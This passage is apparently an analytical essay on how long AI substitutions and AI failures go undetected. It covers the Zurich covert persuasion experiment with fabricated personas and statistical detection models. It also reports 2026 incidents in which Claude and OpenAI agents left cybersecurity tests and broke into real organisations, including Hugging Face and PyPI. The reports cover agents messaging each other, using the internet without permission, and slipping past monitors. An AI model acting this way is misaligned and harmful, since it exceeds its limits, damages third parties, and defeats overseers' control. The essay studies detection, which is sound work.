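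Researchers at the University of Zurich ran a much larger test on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members where people post opinions and invite others to argue against them. Posters award a "delta" to replies that change their minds. For about four months, from November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers posted AI-written replies from accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary users. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas.

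The researchers describe the procedure in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an extended abstract that they wrote while the experiment was still running:

1. Software filtered out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023.
2. It assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the person's posting history. The third condition used a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had earned deltas.
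3. The models wrote 16 replies. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B shared the work in the first two conditions.
4. Another model chose the best reply in a knockout tournament.
5. The account posted the winner after a random delay, usually of around 15 minutes.

A researcher also reviewed every comment for harmful content. The random delay removed one obvious clue, the impossibly fast reply.

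Personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17%, and those from the specially trained model 9%, compared with about 3% for human replies. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded*, criticise the study for not controlling for bots and trolls, and suggest that the models may have been persuading other models, which would mean that some of the users who failed to notice the AI were not human.

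According to the researchers, users "never raised concerns that AI might have generated the comments". But Logan MacGregor, a user who later became a moderator, says in Community Signal's *University of Zurich Researchers Conducted an AI Persuasion Experiment* that he had recognised one of the accounts as a bot. He took it for part of a foreign government's misinformation campaign, although its comments made little sense as propaganda. He regretted not reporting it.

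Others may have kept quiet because of the forum's rules. When the moderators announced the experiment in the CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025), they explained that members could discuss fake AI accounts under that post without breaking Rule 3. Ordinary threads had no such exemption. Members could report suspected bots privately, but the moderators already had a growing backlog of reports. The absence of public complaints is therefore poor evidence that nobody had doubts.

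Few members had much evidence to go on. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the archive that the moderators released, which contains 1,532 comments by 33 accounts in 1,515 threads. With almost exactly one comment per thread, someone who read a single discussion would rarely see two of them. Of the comments, 43% included a claim to a personal identity or experience, such as being a veteran or an immigrant. Anyone who read through one account's history might have found these claims odd, but readers of a pseudonymous forum have no way to check them.

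The researchers disclosed the experiment themselves, as planned, by writing to the moderators on 17 March 2025, after they had collected their data. The moderators told the members 40 days later, on 26 April, after waiting for the university to answer their complaint.

### What Reddit's filters caught

Reddit's software had reacted much sooner. *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reports that Reddit shadow-banned 21 of the researchers' original 34 accounts within two weeks. The owner of a shadow-banned account can still post, but nobody else sees the posts. A spokesperson told Research Live, in *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, that Reddit had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure. But the company's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said Reddit had not known about the experiment, according to 404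 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Both statements can be true if the filters blocked suspicious accounts without anyone asking who ran them or how they produced their comments.

Neither statement explains what the filters detected. They probably flagged the accounts for their behaviour rather than their writing. The researchers assigned the three conditions to posts, not to accounts, so all 34 accounts should have used much the same mixture of models. A filter that recognised the prose would probably have caught the other 13 accounts too, given four months and well over a thousand comments. Accounts run by one team could look suspicious for other reasons, such as their age or shared connections.

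On that reading, the 21 bans count as early suspicions that the accounts were fake, and nobody confirmed that they used AI. The filters were still more effective than the readers, stopping most of the accounts within two weeks. Alpert and Adams ask why the remaining 13 stayed up, and whether Reddit would have acted if the moderators had not investigated.

### The objections and the defence

The moderators objected that nobody had consented and that the forum bans undisclosed AI content. They also objected to the models' personas, which included a male rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers had profiled the people they replied to, and had switched from the "values based arguments" in their approved plan to personalised ones without consulting the ethics commission again. They falsely told the profiling model that the users had given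 informed consent. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I’ve ever seen" in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether members could still trust that they were talking to people.

The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rules but argued that the question was important enough to justify it. They said asking for consent would have made the study unfeasible, because people who know about an experiment behave differently from people facing a real manipulator. They also called their output negligible, at 10 to 15 comments a day among about 7,000. The university at first judged the risks minimal and supported publication, though it gave the principal investigator a formal warning. Its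 ethics committee had advised the team beforehand to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but such advice is not binding in Zurich. After Reddit threatened legal action, the researchers apologised and decided not to publish.

The argument against warning people is sound, and Kober and colleagues' comparison gives it some support, but it justifies secrecy better than it justifies the rest of the design. A test of whether people notice AI could have used ordinary arguments about tax or football, without profiling anyone or inventing a rape. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article suggested asking members, in general terms, whether they would accept secret tests. Members who agreed would have had some warning but would not have known when a test was running or which accounts were involved.

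### Why skill at telling doesn't mean noticing

Participants in a detection experiment check every item for AI authorship, while a member of r/changemyview is thinking about the argument. *Interrupting the Chain* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) gives some idea of how much attention matters. In the study, 504 people judged news fragments, some of them written by models ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. Judgments about origin made within 34 seconds were right 47.8% of the time, and slower ones 56.4%. The comparison is exploratory, and careful participants may simply have been better at the task. Even the people who answered quickly knew to look for AI writing, unlike ordinary readers.

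The participants recognised AI authorship in 58.6% of the false AI-written fragments but only 44.6% of the true ones. This fits the cases of Cursor's support agent and several of the freelancers, where something untrue made people look more closely. Readers have less reason to start looking when a model makes few errors.

AI items are also far more common in most experiments than they were on the forum. A reader who suspected 70% of AI comments and 30% of human ones would score well in many of the studies above. If half the comments were AI-written, 70% of her suspicions would be correct. On r/changemyview, with 15 of the researchers' comments among 7,000 each day and assuming no other bots, she would suspect 10 or 11 of the 15, along with nearly 2,100 comments written by people. Only about one in 200 of her suspicions would be correct, so she would soon learn to ignore them.

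For her suspicions to be right more often than wrong, she would need a clue at least 466 times as common in AI comments as in human ones. An overused adjective is far too weak a clue, but a chatbot's reply to its instructions, left in the text, is probably strong enough. A reviewer's portrait that is for sale on a website of AI-generated faces is similarly strong evidence. This may be why so many of the known cases depended on clues of that kind, even though every reader could see the style of the text.

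A wrong answer in an experiment usually has no consequences. A wrong accusation can insult a colleague or damage a writer's career, and an ICLR author who accused a reviewer risked a lower score. People therefore wait until they are nearly sure before accusing anyone, so they catch far fewer AI texts even if their skill is the same as in the laboratory. With a d′ of 0.77, the higher of the two human scores against GPT-5, someone willing to accuse only one innocent writer in 1,000 would catch about 1% of AI texts.

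### Minimum delays

Covert tests are the only experiments that bear directly on detection delay, because the researchers know when the substitution began. The researchers ended all three of these tests on their own schedule, before anyone had confirmed that AI was being used. The table therefore gives minimum delays, and the true delays could be slightly longer or many times as long.

| Test | AI work began | Secrecy ended | Minimum delay |
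|---|---|---|---|
| Jill Watson, Georgia Tech | January 2016 | 26 April 2016 | More than three months |
| Reading exams | When markers received the scripts | After marking | The marking period |
| Zurich, r/changemyview | November 2024 | 17 March 2025 | 107–136 days |

The Zurich figure is a range because the start date is given only to the month, and it applies only to the earliest comments. If the accounts posted at a steady rate, the average comment had been up for about two months when the moderators received the researchers' message, and the last ones for much less. Minimums like these are still useful, because a waiting-time formula can account for a test that ended with nothing found.

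## What determines the delay: models and competing explanations

Four things have to happen before anyone discovers a substitution. The AI's work reaches people, somebody examines it instead of just using it, the examination raises a doubt, and the doubt reaches a person who can establish the truth. Multiplying these together gives a rough model of how often discoveries occur:

discoveries per week = exposures per week × share examined × chance that an examination raises suspicion × chance that the suspicion reaches someone who can check and confirm it

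The hazard rate is the chance per week that someone discovers a substitution that has gone unnoticed so far. If the rate stays constant, the average delay in weeks is one divided by the rate.

### A radio show with invented numbers

Suppose a radio show has 72,000 listeners a week, about as many as Thy had. The other numbers are invented. Each week, one listener in 10,000 examines the voice, 5% of those listeners become suspicious, and 10% of the suspicions reach someone who can confirm them. That makes 7.2 examinations, 0.36 suspicions and 0.036 discoveries a week, for an average delay of about 28 weeks.

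Thy went unnoticed for 20 to 24 weeks, which is close to the model's estimate. The match doesn't support the model, since equally plausible inputs would give two weeks or ten years. Even if the inputs were right, one show in ten would be noticed in less than three weeks, and one in ten would take more than 64. A single recorded delay is therefore a poor guide to the underlying rate. A delay of 20 weeks is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average of anywhere from five weeks to 15 years.

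The same formula applies to a test that ended with no discovery. If the rate of discovery is constant, the chance that nobody discovers a substitution for a time T is e^(−rate × T). In the Zurich experiment, nobody confirmed the use of AI for at least 107 days. If the average delay were under 36 days, the chance of this would have been less than 5%, so the experiment rules out very short averages but little else.

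Leaving out undiscovered cases also biases the average delay downwards. CNET's explainers and Thy went unnoticed for about 15 weeks on average. The Zurich experiment ran for 107 days without being discovered, so we add those days to the total time but still divide by two, the number of discoveries, which raises the estimate to 23 weeks. This calculation assumes that a news site, a radio station and a forum share one discovery rate, which is doubtful.

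### Which factors are cheap to change

The table changes one input of the radio example at a time.

| Change | Discoveries per week | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.036 | 28 weeks |
| Twice as many listeners | 0.072 | 14 weeks |
| One listener in 1,000 examines the voice | 0.36 | 2.8 weeks |
| Half of suspicions reach someone who can confirm them | 0.18 | 5.6 weeks |
| One extra person examines the show weekly and always follows up | 0.086 | 12 weeks |

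Outsiders can't do much about the size of the audience or the quality of the imitation. It is probably much easier to give people a way to report suspicions and have someone investigate them. On r/changemyview, members could not publicly accuse an account of being AI, and the moderators who received private reports had a backlog. Allowing public accusations or reducing the backlog might have sped up detection more than adding another 100,000 readers.

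The most surprising result is in the last row of the table, where one extra person adds more discoveries than the 72,000 listeners combined. She is no more perceptive than an ordinary listener and has a 5% chance of becoming suspicious each week. But she examines the show every week and always follows up, so she adds 0.05 discoveries a week. A large audience provides little protection if hardly anyone in it is checking.

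### Shared blind spots

That calculation assumes that each examination is an independent chance to notice something. But a checker who misses a clue in the first week may well miss it in the tenth, and other listeners may miss it for the same reason.

Suppose half of all synthetic hosts have an audible flaw that 10% of examiners catch, and the other half have none. The average chance of suspicion is still 5%. With the other inputs unchanged, the flawed hosts go undetected for 14 weeks on average, while the rest go undetected indefinitely unless some other clue exposes them. An audience ten times larger would expose the flawed hosts in about ten days but would not expose the others.

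People seem to differ little in their ability to spot deception. *In their own words* (Junger, Koning and colleagues, 2023) cites a review of 206 studies in which people correctly told lies from truths 54% of the time, and reports that age, education and experience made hardly any difference. A bigger audience therefore mostly adds people who are likely to miss the same things.

Blind spots also make the detection rate fall over time, because the easy cases are found first. In the example with two kinds of host, about 98% of those still unnoticed after a year would be flawless. Something similar may happen with workplace fraud. According to Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*, the median fraud in a 2026 survey lasted 12 months, a third lasted less than six months and 5% lasted more than five years. With a constant detection rate and the same median, 29% would last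 less than six months and 3% more than five years. The survey found more frauds at both extremes, as one would expect if some are much easier to find than others.

The rate can also rise suddenly once newspapers have written about one fake presenter, because listeners elsewhere then know that such fakes exist. In Junger and colleagues' own survey, 69% of people who had avoided a fraud said they had recognised it from what they knew about fraud, while only 7.8% had looked for more information.

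### Leaks from inside

Employees who know about a substitution can expose it without examining the work, so the total rate of exposure is their rate plus the audience's. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) models such leaks. If N people know a secret and each has a chance p of exposing it in a given year, the chance that it has been exposed after t years is 1 − e^(−φt), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

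Grimes estimated p from three scandals, assuming that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did.

| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Minimum p per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, a US surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 in a million |
| Tuskegee study, which withheld syphilis treatment | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 in a million |
| Unsound forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

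Even at the highest of these values, 20 people who knew about an AI presenter would take about 200 years on average to expose it. For them to expose it in 28 weeks on average, each would need roughly a 9% chance of doing so in a year. That seems believable for a radio station, where the worst penalty for a leak is probably dismissal. Grimes also kept the table's values deliberately low by counting whole workforces, even though most of those people probably knew nothing.

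The formula doesn't suit short-lived secrets. Since φ cannot exceed one, the average wait cannot be less than a year, however many people know. Multiplying N by p instead avoids this.

Grimes also assumes that one leak is enough to expose a secret. His later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, keeps that assumption and treats leaks as independent events, so if the number of people keeping a secret stays the same, its age doesn't affect its chance of coming out in the next year. But in the FBI case, Frederic Whitehurst's superiors ignored the hundreds of letters he wrote them between 1992 and 1997. He had plenty of evidence, but it didn't reach anyone willing to act on it until 1998.

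### The fastest possible detector

The 5% chance of suspicion in the radio example depends on how different the AI's work is from the human's. Statisticians have worked out how quickly even a perfect observer, who examines every item, could notice such a difference. This problem, called quickest change detection, originated in factory quality control in the 1920s and 1930s. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) reviews the main results.

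Take the furniture shop where a language model replaced the employee who answered email as Dana. Suppose the human Dana wrote "happy to help" in 10% of her replies, and the model writes it in 21%. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) procedure, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954, would look for the change as follows:

1. Start with a score of zero.
2. For each reply, divide its probability under the model by its probability under the human Dana, and add the natural logarithm of the result to the score. A reply with the phrase adds ln(0.21/0.10), or 0.74. A reply without it subtracts 0.13.
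3. If the score falls below zero, set it back to zero, so that years of ordinary replies can't cancel out a recent change.
4. Raise an alarm when the score reaches a chosen threshold.

While the human Dana is writing, the score tends to fall and so stays near zero. Once the model takes over, the score rises by about 0.05 per reply on average. This average gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new output and the old. It measures how much evidence of the change a typical new reply provides, and is zero if the two kinds of output are statistically identical.

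The threshold determines how often the procedure raises an alarm when nothing has changed. The average number of items between such false alarms is called the average run length. With a threshold of ln(10,000), about 9.2, the average run length is at least 10,000 items.

In 1971 Gary Lorden proved a limit on how fast any procedure can be. When false alarms are rare, the average delay in the worst case is at least about

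ln(average run length between false alarms) ÷ Kullback–Leibler divergence

CUSUM comes close to this limit, and George Moustakides later proved that no procedure does better by Lorden's measure. With 10,000 items between false alarms, the delay is about 184 items at a divergence of 0.05 and about 1,842 at 0.005.

Better imitation can therefore lengthen the delay sharply. If the model used "happy to help" in 13% of replies instead of 21%, the gap between model and human would shrink to just over a quarter of its former size, the divergence would fall to about 0.005, and the delay would be about ten times as long. For small differences, halving the gap roughly quadruples the delay. Tolerating a hundred times as many false alarms, one every 100 items instead of one every 10,000, only halves the delay.

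What these delays mean in practice depends on how much the AI produces.

| Source | Items per week | Delay at divergence 0.05 | Delay at divergence 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop sending 400 replies a day | 2,800 | Half a day | 5 days |
| Radio host making four announcements each weekday | 20 | 9 weeks | 21 months |
| Weekly columnist | 1 | 3.5 years | 35 years |

A column has far more words than a song announcement, so its divergence per item would usually be larger, and the last row therefore overstates the delay. But someone who contributes rarely may still be gone before their work provides enough evidence to detect the substitution.

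### How real detectors compare

Real detectors are slower than the theoretical limit, partly because they don't know exactly how the old and new outputs differ. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) measured how soon software can tell that a language model has started making things up. With one false alarm per 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), the theoretical minimum delay was about 1.3 tokens. The best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens, and at that false-alarm rate they caught fewer than a third of the cases. Invented passages averaged about 11 tokens, so even a successful alarm often came after the passage had ended. Most of the shortfall arose because the detector's score used less than a quarter of the information in its input.

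Chen and Wang (2024), in *Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting*, study how many texts it takes to tell that a source is a language model, which is closer to the problem of an editor who suspects a contributor. Accusing the source as soon as a detector flags one text doesn't work. A detector that is right about 99% of human texts has a 63% chance of wrongly flagging at least one of a human writer's first 100 texts, and that chance approaches certainty as the writer publishes more.

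Their method uses a series of imaginary bets instead. The program starts with one unit of money and bets that the source's detector scores will differ from those of known human texts. It flags the source as AI when its money reaches 20 units. If the source's scores are in fact like the human ones, the chance of this ever happening is at most 5%, however long the betting continues. On news articles by Google models from 2024 and earlier, the best scoring methods needed about 100 texts when the researchers supplied good settings in advance. Most needed around 300 when the program had to estimate the settings itself. Margaux Blanchard had far fewer than 100 known articles.

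Normal output is also hard to define, because a human employee's style changes with the season, her mood and the questions customers ask. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026), which proposes this kind of monitoring for AI models in use, suggests looking for changes in each result given the results before it, instead of treating the results as independent.

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) offers a more optimistic result. It proves that an ideal detector with enough samples can tell machine text from human text if the two differ at all. However, a show may end before it has produced enough samples.

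### Why provenance clues are faster

Lorden's limit applies to the evidence an observer uses, so when the work itself barely differs, the observer can detect a substitution sooner by checking something else. Suppose one real presenter in 1,000 has no staff record and an invented presenter never has one. A missing record then adds ln(1,000), or 6.9, to the score. That is as much evidence as 138 announcements at a divergence of 0.05, or 1,382 at 0.005. A better synthetic voice would make the announcements less informative but would not change the value of the staff record.

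Schnell describes this as changing the experiment. A signed record of how someone produced a text gives the reader more evidence, though the record may be incomplete. Questions also add evidence, because an examiner can choose ones that a human author and an impostor are likely to answer differently. When Jacob Furedi asked Blanchard for her public records requests, he was gathering evidence that he couldn't have found by rereading her pitch.

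People discover everyday lies in much the same way. In an earlier survey that Junger and colleagues summarise, people recalled how they had discovered a lie. Other people's information was the main source for 32% of the lies and physical evidence for 18%, while 8% came out through an unprompted confession. People detected 14.9% of the lies when they heard them and took more than a week to detect 39.7%.

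Provenance clues can also fail. A company can give its synthetic host a staff profile, and a freelancer who submits AI-written work under her real name has real payment details. But each added piece of false background has to match records that other people keep, and better AI writing doesn't make those records easier to fake.

### Why recorded delays mislead

A list of discovered cases makes the typical delay look too short, because it omits cases that nobody has discovered yet. Statisticians call this omission right truncation. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* explains it with a sample of people who had died of COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. Someone whose symptoms began on 20 March could be in the sample only if they died within 16 days, and someone whose symptoms began on 31 March only if they died within five. The sample therefore understates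 the time from first symptoms to death, most severely for recent infections.

To see how large the effect can be, suppose new AI radio hosts start work at a steady rate over one year and all face the discovery rate of 0.036 a week. A journalist who lists every case discovered by the end of the year will list about 55% of the hosts. The average delay for the listed cases will be just under 13 weeks, less than half the true average of 28 weeks.

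*Hospital length of stay for COVID-19 patients* points out that the bias is worse when cases are growing quickly, since more of them are recent. AI substitutions have probably been growing too, so a few quick discoveries in 2026, such as Clickout's, don't show that people have become better at noticing. Even epidemiologists' studies of delays have rarely handled truncation and related biases correctly, according to *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*.

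A scan at one moment has a different bias, because it is more likely to find long-lasting cases. Suppose half of all substitutions last one week and half last 99 weeks, for an average of 50. On any given day, 99% of the substitutions under way will be long ones, and the average total length of those under way will be about 98 weeks. The newspaper audit selected ten reporters who each had at least three flagged articles in one summer, so someone who had used AI for two years was much more likely to qualify than someone who tried it for two weeks.

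But the scan interrupts each case partway through, so the case's age at that moment is shorter than its eventual length. If the discovery rate is constant, the two effects cancel and the average age equals the true average delay. If some cases are harder to discover than others, the average age is higher than the true average delay. An auditor should therefore report these figures as ages, not delays.

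Both methods also miss cases that nobody ever finds, which may be most cases of company fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimate that only a third of frauds come to light in normal times. They used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which led new auditors, regulators, investors and journalists to look closely at its former clients. The University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds* reports that these companies had three times as much detected fraud as others. The estimate depends on Andersen's clients having been about as honest as other companies before the collapse.

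### Three explanations for a long delay

A substitution might last for months because the work is indistinguishable from a human's, because nobody examines it, or because people know and keep quiet. Each explanation corresponds to a low value for a different factor in the discovery model. The explanations also imply different results when someone examines the work.

If the work were indistinguishable from human work, even a careful examination would find nothing. The Reading exams fit this fairly well, since the markers read closely and still missed nearly all the AI-written scripts. Wired's two detectors also classified Blanchard's feature as human-written. But software could distinguish GPT-5's answers from human ones when people did little better than guessing, and Coombes found a clue in Thy's voice once she compared two clips. In most of the cases, it is more accurate to say that ordinary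 people paying normal attention could not tell the difference.

If a substitution lasted because nobody was examining the work, it should end soon after someone first looks closely, as happened at several publishers. Business Insider removed Blanchard's essays within hours of a question about them. The quality of the imitation is unlikely to explain why a chatbot's reply stayed in a Space Daily article for months. The Arthur Andersen evidence also supports this explanation, because frauds already under way were discovered once more people were looking. But it doesn't explain the Reading exams, or peer reviews that authors read very carefully.

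If people knew and kept quiet, an investigation should turn up earlier suspicions that went nowhere, and investigators found these surprisingly often. Rumours had circulated inside ARN, other editors had already rejected Blanchard, and a member of r/changemyview had recognised one of the Zurich accounts as a bot.

Research on corporate fraud also suggests that detection depends partly on what people know and whether they have a reason to speak. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They found that employees, the media and industry regulators played a larger part in detection than investors, auditors and the main securities regulator. Access to information and financial rewards both made people significantly more likely to come forward. In the Association of Certified Fraud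 Examiners' survey *Reporte a las Naciones 2026* (2026), tips exposed 43% of workplace frauds, nearly three times as many as the next most common method.

Early suspicions may be weaker evidence than they appear. After a substitution is exposed, people may remember vague unease as knowledge, and nobody records equally vague doubts about real presenters. The letters that Whitehurst's superiors ignored would be much better evidence than a listener's memory.

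The cases suggest that lack of examination explains most of the long delays at publishers, where very strong clues were public for months. Silence seems more important where colleagues or rivals had private information, as with Thy and Blanchard. Indistinguishable work is the best explanation for the exams and probably for much of the Zurich experiment. Such work is likely to become more common as models improve, but delays won't necessarily get longer where a staff record or an invoice provides the decisive clue.

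### Is an unnoticed substitution harmless?

Someone might object that if nobody notices a substitution, it can't be doing much harm. CADA's listeners got the hip hop they wanted, and the station's audience grew. If a listener can't tell a synthetic voice from a human one, it is hard to say what she loses when the synthetic voice announces the next Beyoncé song. A long period without complaints is also some evidence that nothing has gone obviously wrong, since a costly mistake exposed Cursor's support agent.

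A lack of complaints is evidence of no harm only if people can recognise harm and trace it to its cause, and often they can't. At least 26 of the FBI's 28 specialist hair analysts had given misleading testimony, and innocent people spent decades in prison partly because of the bureau's unsound forensic work. Defendants could hardly have shown that a laboratory method was worthless just from hearing an expert describe it. On a much smaller scale, about two-fifths of the AI-generated newspaper articles that researchers fact-checked contained a false claim, and readers seem not to have challenged most of them.

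Fraud also harms its victims before they notice it. Porte Brown reports a median loss of $40,000 for frauds caught within six months and $1.12 million for those that lasted more than five years. Duration probably doesn't account for all of that 28-fold difference, because senior employees may both steal more and hide it better.

The harm may also fall on people outside the audience, since a listener could enjoy the show without thinking about who might otherwise have had the presenter's job. The Carpet found that Thy was the only presenter across nine ARN stations who outwardly appeared to be from an ethnic minority. It also reports that Teresa Lim, a presenter and voice-over artist, called the move "tokenistic and exploitative" after Thy was exposed as AI. Lim was speaking for the few Asian women in Australian broadcasting who had spent their careers fighting for wider representation.

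This reply doesn't fully answer the objection. When the work is trivial and accurate and displaces nobody, the audience mainly loses the chance to decide whether they mind. CADA's audience kept growing after the exposure, so perhaps few listeners minded, but the station had not given them the chance to say so.

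## How long failures of AI models themselves have gone undetected

One leading AI developer took months to discover that its models had broken into other organisations' computers. It learned in July 2026 of break-ins as early as April, and later that summer it found a case from January. A company that runs an AI model ought to notice quickly when the model does something it shouldn't, because it can record everything the model writes and every command it gives. Thy's listeners and the editors who bought Margaux Blanchard's articles had no such records.

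The operators in these cases knew a model was in use but missed something it did. The delay is therefore the time from the unwanted act until the operator, the victim or an outsider establishes that it happened.

### Three incidents found in a day

Anthropic tests its Claude models before release by having them attack simulated computer networks. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a similar test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its past tests for similar incidents.

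Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the search of 141,006 test runs. Staff found worrying transcripts on the first day, 23 July, and stopped all cybersecurity evaluations. By the next day they had identified three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. They notified the three organisations on 27 July and published their findings on 30 July.

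The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so it had gone undetected for 85 to 114 days. Once somebody looked, they found it in one day. Blanchard's essays at Business Insider had followed the same pattern.

Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that had built the tests, both missed the incidents. Neither knew that the models could reach real systems. Anthropic admits that both companies could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that monitoring the runs live would have helped. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, according to a longer assessment that Anthropic published in September, so a live monitor would have had plenty of time to react.

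Occasional spot checks would probably have missed the three incidents, which took place in six of the 141,006 runs. Someone who read a random 1% of the runs, about 1,400 transcripts, would have had a 6% chance of opening any of the six. To have an even chance, they would have needed to read about 11%, or more than 15,000 transcripts.

### The incident that the first scan missed

Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly, so it had an AI agent search for the relevant transcripts. The agent overlooked a set of runs in which Claude had also had internet access. Staff came across these runs in August because they were assembling files for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. When they scanned the runs, they found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It had gone undetected for about six to eight months.

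Anthropic then searched far more widely, in about 481 million transcripts:

1. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2% of the total.
2. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts.

The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic has no fifth case of the same kind in those records. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of failure, because the first scan would have discarded any transcript without signs of internet access. The model judging the transcripts was also a Claude model, so it may share blind spots with the models it judged.

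Anthropic also tested which of its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth.

| Monitor | Result |
|---|---|
| New live monitors that can block actions | Catch such behaviour reliably |
| The cybersecurity filters used with Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three |
| The filters on autonomous actions in Claude Code, a programming tool | Would have blocked two of the three |
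| New monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards | Would have missed one |

The last monitor missed only the incident that most worried Anthropic, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public registry. The other results may overstate how well the monitors work, because Anthropic already knew what the failures looked like when it ran these tests.

Anthropic found the incidents within a day of looking but misjudged for weeks what kind of failure they were. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (a model's tendency to act as its developers intend). By 9 September, nearly seven weeks after the discovery, it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence selectively to justify carrying on. Its audits before release had not indicated misalignment this severe.

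### Whether the affected organisations had noticed

Anthropic's July post gives two slightly different accounts of whether the affected organisations had detected the activity. It first says that Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, that neither had detected the activity, and that the company was still trying to reach the third. It later says that the affected organisations "had not detected the activity", and that Anthropic had since reached out to all three.

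The two organisations that Anthropic reached had clearly noticed nothing. The only evidence about the third is the broader statement, and "reached out" may mean that Anthropic had sent a message and had no reply. If the broader statement is right, a security company was among those that missed an intrusion. Anthropic says it has also notified everyone affected by the January incident, but it does not say whether any of them had noticed it.

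PyPI, the registry from which programmers install Python software, reacted much faster to the package Mythos 5 uploaded. It automatically removed the package after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it.

PyPI had an easier task than Anthropic's staff, because its defences only had to detect a harmful package, not identify who had made it. Reddit's filters similarly blocked most of the Zurich researchers' accounts, but nobody at Reddit discovered the experiment. In both cases, an automatic check stopped some of the activity but didn't lead anyone to its source. Anthropic learned about the package from its own search in July and then told PyPI where it had come from.

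### OpenAI had warnings

In OpenAI's failure, by contrast, people and software inside the company detected signs of trouble several times before the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the missed warnings, and OpenAI's August technical report gives the dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An AI agent in training leaves a message for other agents |
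| Around 26 May | An internal team sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, but on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | A second alert follows an outage, and OpenAI takes the affected system offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise part of Hugging Face's systems |
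| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | A third alert leads to a new investigation at OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |

OpenAI took nine days to discover that its models had attacked Hugging Face. It recognised how serious the behaviour had become 69 days after the first message between agents, although an internal team had seen part of that behaviour after two weeks. The on-call staff who responded to the June alert traced it to the right evaluation two weeks before the attack.

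In terms of the discovery model, the suspicions didn't reach the people who could have acted on them. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand the messages between agents. OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". Even the much stronger July response didn't end the problem. OpenAI took a system offline and restricted what agents could do, but the agents were on the public internet again on 8 July, the day after evaluations resumed.

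Hugging Face, the victim, detected the intrusion sooner, at most five days after the compromise began. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that the company had detected it "earlier this week", largely with its own AI tools. It might have done so even sooner, but its security software combined the first signals into an alert and ranked it too low to summon the on-call team, according to *Deviant Machines*, a criminological analysis of the year's incidents by Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026).

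Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent system had attacked it, but not whose system it was. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's investigators found stolen Hugging Face credentials among files that their own agents had used. Hugging Face already had the other half of the evidence, having replaced two of those credentials and found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation.

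According to OpenAI's technical report, the alert of 19 July concerned activity on the company's own systems, and nothing at the time connected it with Hugging Face. Without Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI might have needed longer to work out what its agents had done elsewhere. The company's first public account (OpenAI, 2026) says that its security team discovered the anomalous activity internally, which could give the impression that OpenAI had caught the attack itself. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that OpenAI has since said its current monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

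### Other tests, at AISI and Meta

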